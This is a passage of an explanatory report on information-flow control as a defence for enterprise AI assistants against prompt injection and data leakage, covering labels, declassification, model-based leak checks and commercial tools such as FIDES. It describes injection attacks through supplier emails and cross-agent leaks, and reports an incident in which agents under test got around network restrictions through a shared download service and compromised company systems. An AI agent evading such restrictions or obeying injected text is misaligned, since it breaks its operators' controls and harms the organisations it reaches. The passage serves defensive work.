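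Part of the answer is to design the system so that data with different labels doesn't mix. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated networks of agents and tools and measured how much work the labels blocked. The amount blocked correlated closely with how the network was connected (up to 0.96), and also depended on the number of agents and which of them had which tools. This supports giving HR, finance and legal separate assistants and starting a new session for each task. Separation doesn't help when a task needs data from more than one department.

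Software can also try to identify which sources an answer depends on. Costa and colleagues describe a method that does this and then has the model rewrite the answer using only those sources. If the answer to Ben's question about the dispute needed only the memo, Dev could receive it. Other proposals would estimate each source's influence, for example by removing it and seeing whether the assistant's choice changes. The position paper presents these as open research problems, since nobody can yet reliably trace information through a language model.

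The rest has to come from exceptions. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. Its counterpart is declassification, which the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines as a release of restricted data that the rules authorize. If Ben wants Dev to know the total cost of the dispute, including staff time, he can release that one figure even though it comes partly from the salary file.

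Exceptions can also weaken a guarantee. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that ties each release to one recipient, one exact message and one version of each source. Ben's permission would cover the total he saw, and the assistant couldn't reuse it for a longer message or an updated file. Nothing can control what Dev does with the figure afterwards. Prudentia asks users about each message instead of letting them declassify a whole document, because Kolluri and colleagues think the right decision depends too much on the situation.

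That reintroduces the problem of approval fatigue. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of permission requests in its programming assistant, Claude Code, though most of those requests are presumably harmless.

A model can make the decision instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which intercepts every attempt to write or share something and checks it outside the assistant's conversation. A separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records without reading the conversation, so the person asking can't persuade it directly. Between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked across the tests, and the assistant still completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks. The leak rate is low but no longer zero, because the barrier again depends partly on a model's judgment. The researchers did not test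 prompt injection.

### Wrong labels

Someone has to decide which sources to trust and who may read what. Most companies would start from their existing access lists, which can be wrong. Information-flow control enforces a company's access decisions more thoroughly than permission trimming does, including the mistaken ones. If a copy of the salary file is open to all 900 employees, its label will name all of them as permitted readers, and the assistant may send it to any of them.

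Trust labels are even harder to assign, because few systems record who wrote each part of a document. If an employee pastes a supplier's letter into an internal memo, the letter looks like the employee's own writing.

The cautious approach is to distrust anything without a label. One example configuration for Flowsh treats an unlabeled file as untrusted and readable only by the user. This default is safe, but in a company with millions of old files, labels would again block everything. A company could start by labeling the sources that matter most, such as payroll and the outside mailbox, where the right labels are fairly obvious.

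Proof of origin can help. Mail servers can often confirm that a message came from its stated address, and software can check a digital signature on a document. But the position paper warns that a confirmed origin doesn't make text safe, because a criminal may control a supplier's real account.

The checks also have to cover every route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal tests with some safeguards turned off, got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was directing them from outside. The restrictions on direct connections did not cover what the shared service could do on the agents' behalf.

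Restricted data can also reach the wrong reader when one agent passes work to another. In AppOmni's ServiceNow test, a rule on who may read the data, applied to both agents, would have prevented the restricted ticket from being copied into one that the ordinary user could read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a version of CaMeL for several agents that passes instructions and data through separate channels, so that one agent doesn't treat untrusted text from another as instructions.

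### False answers that break no rule

Some attacks succeed without sending data to anyone unauthorized. A supplier's email could lead the quarantined model to leave a price increase out of Ben's summary. The summary goes only to Ben, so no rule is broken. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and mention an email that makes the summary come back empty.

A company can forbid untrusted text from supplying the content of an action as well as from influencing the decision to take it. This is sensible for a bank account number, and SPA does it by default. It makes no sense for a summary of outside mail, which consists of outside text, or for a summary of a job application, even one that exaggerates the candidate's experience. Labels can at least show Ben which parts of an answer came from outside, so he knows what to check before acting on it.

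### Use in commercial products

In May 2026 Microsoft released one of these systems, FIDES, as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers building their own agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). According to Microsoft, the software labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public, private or limited to particular users, and checks the rules before a sensitive tool runs. Microsoft also advises designers to assume that an attacker or a model's mistake could trigger any action that a user's request could trigger.

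There is no public confirmation that any finished assistant, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini Enterprise, Agentforce and Rovo, enforces labels in this way. Copilot has some of the parts, such as sensitivity labels that carry over to the files it generates and the preview setting that excludes outside email. But a reader rule covering the routes used in ReLeak would have stopped those attacks, so Copilot either had no such rule or didn't apply it to those routes.

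The test results suggest that vendors might hesitate because customers notice at once when an assistant refuses to answer a supplier, but may never learn that an attack was prevented. A company that builds its own payroll or invoice agent is in a better position because it knows which few sources the agent reads, who may see them and which actions need a person's approval.
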